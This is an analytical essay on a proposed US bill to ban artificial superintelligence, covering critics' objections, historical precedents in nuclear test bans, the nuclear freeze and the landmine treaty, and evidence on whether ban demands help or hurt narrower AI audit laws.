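The bill is less restrictive for the hospital than PauseAI's proposal because it doesn't use an exam score to decide what counts as advanced. Even if officials counted the original training together with the fine-tuning, the hospital could process more than nine trillion tokens of text before reaching 10²⁵ FLOP. But if it had chosen Llama 3.1 405B, the pause would immediately stop its work on patients' notes.

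The precursor ban could change every row because it doesn't depend on training compute. If the company's existing model can greatly accelerate AI research, keeping it would be illegal, and customers would lose a product that the pause alone would leave in use. The hospital's older model is unlikely to have any of the listed traits, though a small model trained by better methods might.

### Reactions to the announcement

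The bill's text was not yet available on 3 September, so critics who responded that day could object only to the idea. Gary Marcus, who had signed the 2023 letter, posted that day that he opposed a permanent ban. The later text did not address his objection, although the sponsors could do so fairly easily by adding a condition for lifting the ban. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, wanted a "more measured approach". Better definitions alone probably wouldn't satisfy the group, because its objection is to the bill's scope.

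Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, presented the bill as a way to hold companies "to their words". It quoted Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic as having promised to stop or pause if their technology outpaced their safeguards. The office's claim is questionable because those promises were conditional, while the bill would halt training above 10²⁵ FLOP whether or not a model had shown a dangerous ability. A law enforcing the promises would require each company to stop when its own conditions were met.

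The office also claimed that none of the three had taken "meaningful steps" to back up these promises. This claim was too harsh on OpenAI, which had just put its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold until 28 August. It was fairer to Anthropic, which in February had dropped its general promise to pause.

### Objections to the text

Schlangen's main charge in Reason is that the bill would ban AI that people already use. He bases this on the sponsors' September press release, in which they said that AI models can get round restrictions to hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". The bill lists both abilities. If the sponsors are right, some current models from the leading laboratories would be illegal as soon as the law took effect.

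A defender could answer that automating "the process" of AI research means doing all of it without people, which is more than the press release claimed. In a statement reprinted by the Orlando Advocate, Casar said the bill would halt the capacity for AI to develop new AI "instead of humans", which supports this narrower reading. But the bill also covers systems that only "greatly accelerate" research, so it is broader than he described.

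Reason cites an estimate by METR, the evaluation group, that suggests how hard those two words would be to apply. In November, METR judged that Anthropic's models were getting better at clearly defined tasks roughly twice as fast as in an earlier period, and that most of the speed-up came from using AI in research. If the rate rose from 1 to 2 and AI supplied more than half of the increase, the rate without AI would have been below 1.5. AI therefore made progress at least a third faster than it would otherwise have been. Judges could disagree about whether that is a great acceleration, and the company would want to know before its executives risked prison.

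Schlangen also objects, less persuasively, that the criminal penalties cover reckless acts as well as intentional ones. People can build a dangerous system without intending to, and a law that required intent would let executives ignore their own test results. His objection is strong only when combined with the vague list of traits, because people can't sensibly weigh the risk of breaking a rule they can't interpret. The sponsors would do better to replace "greatly accelerate" with a test that the department publishes in advance than to excuse recklessness.

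He adds that the bill mentions "recursive self-improvement" (AI repeatedly designing and building better AI) only once and never defines it. Yet Casar told reporters that recursive self-improvement was exactly what the bill targeted. The listed ability to automate research overlaps with much of this, but a model that helps human researchers work faster is very different from one that improves itself without them.

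Critics can also object that under the bill America would stop while China continued, an objection Scott Alexander considered unfair to most supporters of a pause. The bill would make it US policy to seek international agreements, coordinate with allies and use export controls, and Casar wants "no one, anywhere" to build AI too powerful to control. But the American pause would begin without waiting for any other government to agree. Export controls might slow Chinese developers, and America might not lose much of its lead in a short pause. It would lose much more if the department took three years to staff, as long as the consumer bureau took to get a confirmed director. The sponsors could make the pause conditional on China's, but that would give China control over when it started.

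### After the November elections

Sanders and Casar said in September that the bill should be a top priority if Democrats won back Congress, according to Common Dreams. Democrats then won both chambers in the November midterms, and both bills were still in committee afterwards, Landes reported. Representative Yassamin Ansari, an original House sponsor, wants the bill's measures on the agenda from the first day.

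The election makes a hearing more likely but doesn't remove the main obstacles. Bills expire at the end of each two-year Congress, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce theirs after the new Congress meets in January 2027. Under the Senate's usual rules, they would need 60 of its 100 votes to end debate. Donald Trump could then veto the bill, and overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in each chamber. He told the United Nations the day before the sponsors introduced the bill that "we will only encourage superintelligence".

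Casar has already started to ask for less. In early November he posted "Ban RSI", short for recursive self-improvement. According to Reason, he told the podcast *Machine Gods* that a "skinny bill" on the subject would be a high priority and might win Republican support. He wanted it to apply until people had better control of the situation, so he was proposing a pause, despite the word "ban" in his slogan. When the interviewer asked how such a ban would work, Casar pointed to the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which doesn't define recursive self-improvement either.

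## What earlier ban campaigns won

Governments have faced simple demands from mass campaigns before. In the 1950s, campaigners wanted an end to nuclear tests and eventually got a treaty that moved the tests underground. The nuclear freeze campaign of the 1980s won a vote in the US House of Representatives but no binding rule. Landmine campaigners in the 1990s got almost exactly the ban they asked for, although several of the largest military powers never joined it.

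### Nuclear tests

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll. It exploded with about two and a half times the expected force. Radioactive dust from the explosion, called fallout, landed on a Japanese fishing boat, and its radio operator died that September. Campaigners in Japan collected over 30 million signatures against hydrogen bombs. In 1958 the chemist Linus Pauling gave the United Nations a petition from more than 9,000 scientists, who asked for an international agreement "to stop the testing of nuclear bombs".

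The petition made no distinction between tests in the air and tests underground, but diplomats had to make one because underground tests were harder to verify. A country could detect an atmospheric explosion from abroad, but a small underground one looked much like an earthquake on a seismograph, so the Americans wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites. By early 1963 they insisted on seven inspections a year, while the Soviet Union would accept only three.

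In July 1963 American, British and Soviet negotiators set aside a ban on all underground nuclear tests, which they couldn't agree on, and finished a treaty in less than two weeks. Its first article, printed in Hansard (1963), prohibits nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, and prohibits underground explosions only if radioactive debris reaches another country. The preamble of the *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere* (1963) commits the three governments to seek an end to all tests, which was the campaigners' original goal.

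The treaty largely solved the problem that had frightened people. The UN's scientific committee on radiation estimates that the average person's yearly dose from the tests peaked in 1963 at a little over 0.1 millisieverts and had fallen to about 0.005 by 2000. Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)* notes that France and China did not sign. France tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980, but the dose still fell because the three signatories had done most of the atmospheric testing.

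Testing continued after the 1963 treaty, though nearly all of it was underground. The nuclear powers carried out a record 178 tests in 1962 and roughly 1,400 more after 1963. The United States tested about twice as many weapons after the treaty as before it, partly because President Kennedy had promised his military chiefs a vigorous underground programme in return for their support for the treaty.

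Encyclopaedia Britannica's *Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty* traces the treaty's origins to worldwide public concern about radiation from atmospheric tests. Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, later gave much of the credit to Pauling and two campaign groups, the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy and Women Strike for Peace. The main rival explanation is the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, which frightened Kennedy and Khrushchev into seeking an agreement. The crisis better explains the timing, since people had already been demanding a test ban for eight years. But the campaign is the better explanation of why the leaders chose to restrict testing, and why a treaty that ended only visible tests satisfied so many people.

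That satisfaction weakened public pressure for a full test ban. The historian Paul Boyer, in *From Activism to Apathy* (1984), described how quickly Americans lost interest in nuclear weapons after 1963. Governments did not finish a treaty banning all nuclear tests until 1996, and it has never entered into force.

### The nuclear freeze

In 1979 several American peace groups wanted the United States to stop making and deploying nuclear weapons, whatever the Soviet Union did. Wittner recounts in *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact* that Randall Forsberg, a doctoral student in arms control at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told them most Americans would agree if they asked both countries to stop. While working earlier as a typist at a peace research institute in Stockholm, Forsberg had read about the dispute over whether a nuclear test ban should allow three or seven inspections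 a year, and wondered why nobody had settled on five.

Forsberg's *Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race* came out in April 1980. It said the United States and the Soviet Union should adopt a "mutual freeze on the testing, production and deployment of nuclear weapons", according to the text quoted in the Heritage Foundation's *The Hard Facts the Nuclear Freeze Ignores*. The freeze would also cover missiles, and new aircraft designed mainly to deliver nuclear weapons. In Time's *Thinking About The Unthinkable*, Forsberg said the goal "had to be simple, effective and bilateral in order to involve people".

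The demand was short, but a specialist wrote it, and it specified which activities had to stop, which weapons were covered and which two countries had to comply. The two sides would still have had to agree on which bombers counted, since many carry both nuclear and ordinary bombs, and on whether either side could replace a worn-out missile with a new one of the same type.

The nuclear freeze proposal attracted little attention until voters in three Massachusetts state senate districts backed it in November 1980. In November 1982, eight of the nine states that voted on a freeze approved it.

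Many specialists objected to the freeze. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative research group, called it "a false answer to the very real problems of nuclear weapons". Critics argued that it would preserve the Soviet advantage in large land-based missiles and stop the United States from replacing vulnerable weapons with ones that could survive a first strike. They also thought nobody could reliably check what weapons factories were producing. Supporters answered that a complete halt is easier to verify than a numerical limit, because a single new missile proves a violation and inspectors don't have to count the rest. This argument works well for missile tests and large deployments, which satellites can see, but less well for warheads made in factories.

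President Reagan called the freeze "a very dangerous fraud" in March 1983. In a resolution passed on 4 May by 278 votes to 149, the House asked him to negotiate with the Soviet Union on "when and how" to achieve a freeze, which left the details to an administration that opposed the idea. An amendment by Elliott Levitas, a Georgia Democrat, would have ended the freeze if arms reductions did not follow within a reasonable, specified period.

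Later that month the House voted 239 to 186 to release money for the MX, a new long-range nuclear missile that a freeze would have stopped. The House has 435 members, so about 80 of them must have voted for both the freeze and the missile money. The Senate rejected the freeze in October, and the two countries never agreed to one.

Historians disagree about whether the campaign influenced Reagan's arms control policy. Jeffrey Knopf, in *Domestic Society and International Cooperation* (1998), argued that it helped persuade the administration to open talks on long-range weapons in 1982. Paul Lettow, in *Ronald Reagan and His Quest to Abolish Nuclear Weapons* (2005), gave more weight to Reagan's own long-standing wish to abolish nuclear weapons. The dates partly support both views. The talks opened in June 1982, the month when about a million people demonstrated in New York. But the first big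 agreement, which eliminated a class of US and Soviet missiles, came in 1987, after Mikhail Gorbachev had taken power and the American movement had faded. The campaign plausibly hastened the talks, but the case that it helped bring about the 1987 agreement is much weaker.

### Landmines

Six organisations founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in October 1992. They demanded a complete ban on using, producing, stockpiling and transferring antipersonnel mines, which explode when a person steps on them or touches a tripwire.

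Governments tried narrower rules first. At a conference in May 1996, they agreed on a stricter mines protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that regulates particular weapons. The text, published in the Geneva International Centre for Humanitarian Demining's *Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*, has separate articles for antipersonnel mines in general, for those that are not remotely delivered, and for remotely delivered mines, such as those scattered from aircraft. An Austrian diplomat at the conference was so frustrated by the lack of progress toward a ban that he drafted one himself.

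That October, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited other governments to return to Ottawa within about a year to sign a ban. Campaigners took part in the negotiations, which were based on Austria's draft. Governments adopted the Ottawa Convention on 18 September 1997, and 122 countries signed it that December.

| | 1996 protocol | 1997 Ottawa Convention |
|---|---|---|
| Mines covered by the antipersonnel rules | Those "primarily designed" for a person to set off | Those "designed" for a person to set off |
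| Use | Allowed in fenced, marked and guarded areas, or if the mines destroy and deactivate themselves | Forbidden in all circumstances |
| Mines that metal detectors can't find | Forbidden, but countries could delay for up to nine years | Forbidden |
| Stockpiles | Allowed | Destroy within four years, apart from a few for training |
| Mined land | Clear "without delay" after fighting ends | Clear within ten years, with possible extensions |

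Because of the word "primarily" in the protocol, a government could argue that a mine had some other main purpose and that its ability to kill a passer-by was secondary. The Ottawa negotiators removed the word. But China, India, Russia and the United States all accepted the protocol, an advantage over the ban, which none of them joined.

The Convention's definition, in the text published by UNMAS, the UN's mine action service, covers mines "designed to be exploded by the presence, proximity or contact of a person". It excludes mines designed for vehicles, even those with anti-handling devices. Landmine Monitor's *Antivehicle Mines with Antihandling Devices* quotes the Convention's explanation that such a device goes off when somebody tampers with the mine or "otherwise intentionally" disturbs it. People can therefore dispute whether the exclusion covers a vehicle mine so sensitive that a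 farmer could set it off by accident.

The Convention also allows weapons that a soldier fires by remote control. Australia's implementing law makes this explicit by excluding any "command-detonated munition" from the definition of a mine (Australian Government, 1998). Canada's law has a broader definition, which covers mines "designed, altered or intended" for a person to set off, so it clearly includes an artillery shell that a fighter has converted into a mine (Department of Justice Canada).

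The United States stayed out of the treaty, arguing that it needed mines on the Korean peninsula, according to the Arms Control Association's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*. Axworthy told BNN Bloomberg (*Ukraine and five other countries leaving Canada-led treaty that banned landmines*, 2025) that President Clinton had come "very close" to signing before the Pentagon objected. The United States followed much of the ban anyway. Before sending antipersonnel mines to Ukraine in 2024, it had stopped producing and transferring them, used them in only one isolated incident, and paid for more mine clearance than anyone else.

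### What the landmine ban changed

According to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026), 94 countries have finished destroying their stockpiles, a total of more than 55 million mines, and 32 have cleared all their known minefields since 1999. The 1996 protocol probably would not have produced such substantial results, because it let countries keep and lay mines.

The effect on casualties is harder to measure. Último Segundo's *A volta das minas terrestres* (2026) reports that annual casualties fell from about 25,000 in 1999 to 3,300 in 2013. But the International Campaign to Ban Landmines' *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025) counted 165,724 casualties from 1999 to 2024, an average of about 6,400 a year, and its chart shows fewer than 10,000 in every year. The 25,000 is probably an early estimate and the 3,300 a count of recorded cases, so comparing them exaggerates the fall.

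Recorded casualties have since risen again, to 6,929 in 2025. In 2024, at least a quarter of casualties came from weapons outside the ban, namely vehicle mines, cluster bomb remnants and other unexploded or abandoned ordnance. Another third came from improvised mines. The ban covers most of these, but armed groups make their own.

Campaigners received the 1997 Nobel Peace Prize for the treaty, and scholars generally give them a lot of credit. Richard Price argued in *Reversing the Gun Sights* (1998) that they changed which weapons governments considered acceptable. The campaigners also had an unusually favourable target. A 1996 study for the International Committee of the Red Cross, which dozens of military officers endorsed, found that antipersonnel mines had little military value, so a government could give them up without expecting to lose a war.

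Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the Convention in December 2025, and Finland and Poland followed early in 2026. They cited the "security situation in our region", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). Yet in January 2024 Latvia's armed forces had advised against leaving, and that December Estonia's commander had said there was no need to. Poland plans to acquire almost 15 million mines, and Finland plans to start producing a million in 2028 (The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026)). Poland's figure alone equals more than a quarter of all the mines that members have destroyed.

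Ukraine, which can't complete a withdrawal while at war, declared in July 2025 that it was suspending the Convention. Human Rights Watch considers the suspension unlawful and reports that Ukraine has produced and used new mines, including some delivered by drone. Russia, which never joined, has used mines extensively in Ukraine since 2022.

The withdrawals did not cause last year's rise in casualties, because the first three took effect only on 27 December 2025. Half of the year's casualties were in Myanmar and Syria, which have never joined the Convention. The Convention still has 162 members, and 35 countries are outside it, according to Boursorama's *Menaces sur le traité d'interdiction des mines antipersonnel*.

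### What carries over to AI

The nuclear freeze is the closest precedent for a mutual AI pause. Forsberg applied the demand to two countries instead of one, which made it much easier to support but did not make politicians' promises binding. An American politician could vote for a freeze and for a new missile in the same month. A politician today could just as easily endorse a pause with China while funding the data centres that the pause would leave idle.

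The negotiators of the 1963 test ban prohibited the explosions they could detect from abroad and left out underground tests, which were harder to verify. AI negotiators under similar pressure would probably limit the largest training runs and leave out reinforcement learning, which is harder to inspect. That would be a worse bargain. Moving bomb tests underground kept most of the fallout out of the air, which was what the public feared, but a model that gains a dangerous ability through reinforcement learning is no safer than one that gains it in pre-training.

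Landmines were much easier to define than superintelligence. An expert can take a mine apart and see whether a footstep will set it off. Nobody can determine a model's abilities by inspecting its parameters in this way, so officials have to infer them from tests. Arguments over the Ottawa definition concern unusual cases such as anti-handling devices, while drafters of a superintelligence ban disagree about the basic meaning of the term. Chips are the nearest AI equivalent to mines because inspectors can find and count them, but most chips do harmless work.

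Mines were already injuring people when the campaign began, and survivors could describe their injuries to diplomats in person. AI campaigners can point to the break-in at Hugging Face, but a ban on superintelligence would cover systems that don't exist yet.

The earlier bans did a lot of good even when only some countries joined, because each country that stopped laying mines or testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere reduced the harm. A partial AI agreement could likewise reduce fraud or job losses. It would offer much less protection if MIRI is right that a single superintelligence anywhere could kill everyone.

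The withdrawals should worry anyone drafting an AI treaty. Five countries left the mine ban even though two of their military commanders had recently said they could do without mines, and governments expect far more from frontier AI than they did from mines. MIRI's draft requires 12 months' notice to withdraw, twice what the Ottawa Convention requires in peacetime, but that is still too short to build safeguards that don't depend on the treaty.

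## Whether demanding a ban helps or hurts narrower proposals

Campaigners in the 1950s demanded an end to all nuclear tests and in 1963 got a treaty banning all but underground ones. A campaign to ban superintelligence might similarly win audits or licensing even if it never wins the ban, but it might also turn legislators against those narrower measures.

The argument that demanding a ban helps narrower proposals is based on bargaining. Legislators often look for a position between the two sides, so a stronger opening demand leads to a stricter compromise. A proposed ban may also make an audit requirement look mild. *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring* (2018) describes a related effect in numerical guesses. Someone who has just been thinking about 15 pounds may find 1,000 pounds too high a guess for a giraffe's weight, because guesses far from the first number feel extreme. Similarly,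 a senator who has just read a bill for a ban might find doing nothing extreme. The comparison is loose because companies also pay lobbyists to persuade the senator to accept weaker rules.

Demanding a ban could hurt narrower proposals by damaging a campaign's reputation. Opponents can present every narrow rule as a step towards a ban, and a legislator who distrusts the campaign's final aim may refuse its first request. The demand can also use up meeting time. If a campaign spends its half-hour with an MP's researcher defining superintelligence, it has no time left to discuss incident reports.

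### A bargaining example

Suppose laws can be scored for strictness from 0 (no law) to 100 (a ban on superintelligence). A duty to publish a safety policy, which the companies already accept, scores 10, and yearly independent audits score 40. These scores are invented. Legislators settle between the companies' offer and the campaign's demand:

settlement = offer + weight × (demand − offer)

The weight runs from 0 to 1 and measures how seriously legislators take the campaign. At a weight of 0.5, demanding audits produces a law that scores 25, and demanding a ban produces one that scores 55. A campaign that wants audits should therefore ask for more than audits, provided legislators take it just as seriously. If demanding a ban cuts the weight below one-sixth, the resulting law scores less than the 25 that demanding audits would have produced.

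The bill may also fail, so the last column multiplies the settlement by the chance that a law passes.

| Demand | Weight | Settlement | Chance of passing | Expected strictness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audits | 0.5 | 25 | 60% | 15 |
| Ban, campaign keeps its credibility | 0.5 | 55 | 40% | 22 |
| Ban, campaign loses credibility | 0.2 | 28 | 40% | 11.2 |
| Ban, opponents fight much harder | 0.5 | 55 | 20% | 11 |

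If the weight stays at 0.5, the ban is the better demand as long as the chance of passing stays above about 27%. Demanding a ban can therefore lose the campaign quite a lot of goodwill, though not all of it, and still be the better choice.

Legislators can't enact 55% of a ban on superintelligence, so a ban and an audit don't fit on the scale as larger and smaller amounts of the same thing. Legislators might instead pass a strict but poorly aimed rule, such as a cap on the size of data centres.

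### Experiments on radical flanks

One group can demand a ban while another asks for audits. Sociologists call the more extreme part of a movement its radical flank. The radical flank effect is the increase or decrease it causes in support for moderate groups.

Radical groups usually demand more than moderates and also behave more disruptively, so it is hard to tell which of the two affects support for moderates. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, varied them separately. In their first experiment, 1,116 people read about an animal rights group. Some read that it wanted better conditions on farms, and others that it wanted people to stop eating animals. The group either held peaceful marches or blocked traffic and threw blood over meat trucks. Everyone then read the same description of a second, moderate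 group and rated it.

The second experiment, with 1,656 people, varied a climate group's demands and tactics. The group wanted either to phase out fossil fuels in cars and buildings over 15 years or to end all fossil fuel use within one year. It either marched or damaged property and threw stones at employees' cars.

One group's radical tactics raised support for a moderate group from 5.01 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale in the animal rights experiment, and from 69.3 to 73.2 out of 100 in the climate experiment. Radical demands had no significant effect on that support in either experiment. Simpson and colleagues suspect that outsiders learn more about a group from its actions than from its stated aims.

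AI groups such as PauseAI mostly combine a radical demand with peaceful marches. When one group in the experiments did this, support for the moderate group was higher than when both groups were moderate, by 0.22 points in the first experiment and 1.75 points in the second. Both differences are small enough to be chance. In the animal rights experiment, the radical demand cut support for the group that made it from 4.46 to 2.53, about twice the fall that radical tactics caused.

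This is discouraging for anyone who plans to demand a ban only to make audits easier to win. But a ban on superintelligence is far more popular than a ban on meat, with roughly two-thirds of Americans in favour in most polls. Because it is more popular, demanding it would probably hurt campaigners less, but it might also do less to make audits look moderate.

The experiments' conditions favoured a positive effect. Participants read about the two groups in quick succession, which sharpens the contrast, and no opponent claimed that the groups were the same people. The experiments also measured public opinion of the groups, not how legislators voted.

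The evidence for the bargaining mechanism is better when people judge proposals rather than organisations. In six survey experiments on other political issues, adding an extreme proposal made the mainstream proposal on the same side look more centrist and increased support for it. The findings on proposals and organisations are compatible, because a voter can find an audit law sensible without coming to like the charity that campaigns for it. Legislators also judge proposals when they vote on bills.

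An unpopular demand can reduce support for the protest itself. Good Authority reported two surveys in which describing American protests as being for "defund the police", rather than against police brutality, cut support for them by about 20 percentage points. The surveys didn't cover moderate reform groups, so they can't show whether the demand helped or hurt those groups.

### Just Stop Oil and Friends of the Earth

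In November 2022 the climate group Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25, the motorway around London, for a week by climbing the gantries above it. YouGov surveyed the same 1,415 people before and after the protests for Social Change Lab. Support for Friends of the Earth, a more moderate environmental group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth. The study later appeared in a scientific journal as *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations* (Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues, 2024).

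The survey had no comparison group, and the COP27 climate summit took place during the same fortnight, so people who followed the news closely might have noticed both. Social Change Lab replies that awareness of Just Stop Oil was associated with support for Friends of the Earth but not with support for climate policies. Coverage of the summit, it argues, should have raised both. This defence is reasonable but awkward for campaigners, because an AI group that wants an audit law gains little if the public likes the group more but doesn't become more supportive of the law.

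The survey couldn't separate the effect of Just Stop Oil's demand from the effect of its tactics, but later research suggests that few people knew what the demand was. For *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil’s civil disobedience*, Berglund, Davis and Finnerty (2026) questioned 250 people in July 2023. While 83% had heard of the group, only 17 people could describe its demand, an end to new oil, gas and coal licences, with reasonable accuracy. The sample was small and not representative, but a demand that hardly anyone knows can't do much to make other groups look moderate.

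The same research found that the group's publicity initially drew attention to its issue. British newspapers ran 106 articles mentioning oil or gas licences in March 2023 and 1,304 in August, as coverage of Just Stop Oil surged. But in the months when the group got most attention, reporters wrote about the protesters instead. Of the Guardian articles that mentioned the group, 19 of 27 stated its demand clearly in April 2022, compared with 2 of 34 in June 2023.

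Opponents also used Just Stop Oil to attack Labour, a moderate party that wanted to stop new oil and gas licences. The energy secretary, Grant Shapps, called Labour the "political wing of Just Stop Oil". Public support for stopping new licences fell that summer, mainly among Conservative voters, but had recovered by early 2025. Berglund and colleagues think the government's arguments caused the dip, since so few people knew what Just Stop Oil wanted. Labour won the next election, so the attack did no obvious lasting damage.

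### What happened to narrower AI measures

Pollsters don't seem to have tested whether hearing a demand for an AI ban changes support for audits. The AI Policy Institute instead asked voters to choose between measures. They preferred compulsory government review of the most capable models to voluntary review by 65% to 22%, so compulsory rules may seem reasonable to voters even without a demand for a ban.

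Researchers have tested arguments more than demands. The Centre for Future Generations' *AI risk communication for public mobilization* reported a test with 1,063 respondents in which risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people and existential risk had the least. This result is a problem both for a ban on superintelligence and for audits of catastrophic risk, because campaigns for either need much the same argument.

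Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) describes focus groups and dial tests, in which people register their reactions as they listen. The researchers had planned to start with present-day worries, move on to catastrophe and then call for regulation, but found they first needed an example of actual harm to make catastrophe plausible. They used the Hugging Face break-in, which also prompted participants to talk about *Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

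Demands for a ban became much more prominent with the Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025. Narrower measures have had mixed results since then.

| Date | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | New York's RAISE Act | Signed, with much lower penalties |
| Early 2026 | Utah's HB 286 | Died after the White House opposed it |
| July 2026 | Illinois's SB 315 | Signed, with the audits California had dropped |
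| September 2026 | California's two bills on AI auditors | Signed, but neither makes audits compulsory |
| September 2026 | White House Accord | Signed, but voluntary |
| November 2026 | Federal FRONTIER Act | Sponsor's new outline preserves more state laws |

So ban demands haven't stopped narrow measures from passing, but that doesn't mean they helped. Illinois legislators copied much of their bill from bills that the California and New York legislatures had passed before the Statement. The White House Accord came six days after Bernie Sanders introduced his ban, but also after the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI's first pause and Dario Amodei's call for outside evaluators. The failure in Utah is equally weak evidence that ban demands do harm, because politicians in Washington had tried to block state AI laws before the Statement.

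Legislators' statements offer a little evidence about whether demanding a ban helps or hurts narrower proposals. Greg Casar's "skinny bill" looks like bargaining, although it would still be a prohibition. The British government responded to calls for a ban by talking about targeted action, which might have been a concession or a polite refusal.

### Leicht's argument and the reply

Leicht's *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (September 2025) argues that a popular movement would probably damage work on narrower proposals. People join movements for specific demands and feel betrayed when leaders change them, but useful AI policy keeps changing. A movement built around a 10²⁵ FLOP threshold, for example, would already have been stuck with an unworkable demand when he wrote. Road-safety campaigners could move from seat belts to speed limits because everyone could count the deaths, whereas nobody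 can see the risk of extinction fall. Modest requests such as whistleblower protection are easier to defend, but he thinks they are too small to rally a movement.

Leicht also expects the most visible protesters to shape what legislators think of everyone in the field, because few people know it well. He fears for the public support that already exists, too. Earlier in 2025, 99 senators voted to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws, and Leicht believes they did so because they thought the opposition was genuine. If funders build a movement, opponents can dismiss even spontaneous anger as paid for.

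The record partly supports him. PauseAI still uses 10²⁵ FLOP as one of its thresholds. But Stop the AI Race kept drawing protesters after it switched from demanding a pledge to demanding a treaty, so at least a small group can change its demands. The point about funding is plausible, but it applies to any organised campaign, including one for audits.

Campaigners reply that narrow requests fail without pressure. They can point to the weakening of California's SB 53 and the defeat of Utah's modest bill. Leicht's own example supports their case, because he credits public opposition with defeating the moratorium, though he objects to organising such opposition.

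Others argue that the public is already ahead of the specialists. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* cites an NBC News poll in which AI had a worse net rating than ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency, and argues that ordinary worries about jobs, cyberattacks and surveillance connect to the fear of losing control. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* says specialists should guide this energy and stop correcting people who complain about data centres, because the corrections sound condescending. Leicht would call this capture by other causes, but whether it is depends on what the enlarged movement asks for.

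The reply makes a stronger case that pressure matters than that the pressure has to be for a ban. A large march for audits would help audits more directly than a march for a ban would. But if Leicht is right that nobody marches for audits, a campaigner who wants pressure has to ask for something bigger and accept some of the reputational damage.

Some specialists want a ban but won't say so. *Reasons to sign a statement to ban superintelligence* addresses safety researchers who agreed with such a statement but declined to sign it. Keeping quiet may protect their access to legislators for a while. But when opponents find out that an expert who publicly asks for audits privately favours a ban, they can accuse the expert of hiding their real aim.

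### Different groups, different demands

Campaigners could divide the work, with one group marching for a ban while another negotiates audits. In the bargaining example, suppose companies fear the first group and raise their offer from 10 to 20. The second group, still demanding audits with a weight of 0.5, now gets 30 instead of 25. But if legislators confuse the two groups and the second group's weight falls below 0.25, it gets less than the 25 it would have got alone.

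Moderates may be able to avoid this confusion by actively distancing themselves from radicals' actions. In *They're going too far*, a preprint on an experiment with 1,407 Austrian adults, radical climate activists raised support for a moderate group only when the moderates did this. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, a preprint on a much larger French experiment with 8,001 people, found no benefit for moderates. Occupying offices, blocking transport and damaging infrastructure lowered support even for climate policies such as a carbon tax. Smaller studies of 178 Australian students and 511 Britons, described in Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025), found that extreme protests hurt the activists but not the wider cause. Disruption would be a risky way for AI campaigners to help their moderate allies, because it could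 also reduce support for policy.

AI groups that want a ban are not well separated from those that want narrower rules. The Future of Life Institute has backed both SB 53 and a ban, so an opponent of the next audit bill can easily link it to a ban. Leicht adds that protest groups and policy organisations are likely to share funders. The Alliance for Secure AI did distance itself from Sanders's bill by asking for a "more measured approach". But a moderate group that criticises a ban also gives legislators a reason to vote against the ban, and someone who thinks a ban is necessary can't honestly join in that criticism. They can still criticise disruptive tactics, or argue that audits are worth having whether or not a ban follows.

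Leicht would prefer groups that each represent a particular constituency, such as workers worried about their jobs or artists worried about copyright. His model is Encode, a youth advocacy group that has worked on laws against child sexual abuse material. Legislators have little reason to suspect these groups of wanting a ban on superintelligence. But artists who win a good copyright deal may stop campaigning while the companies keep training larger models.
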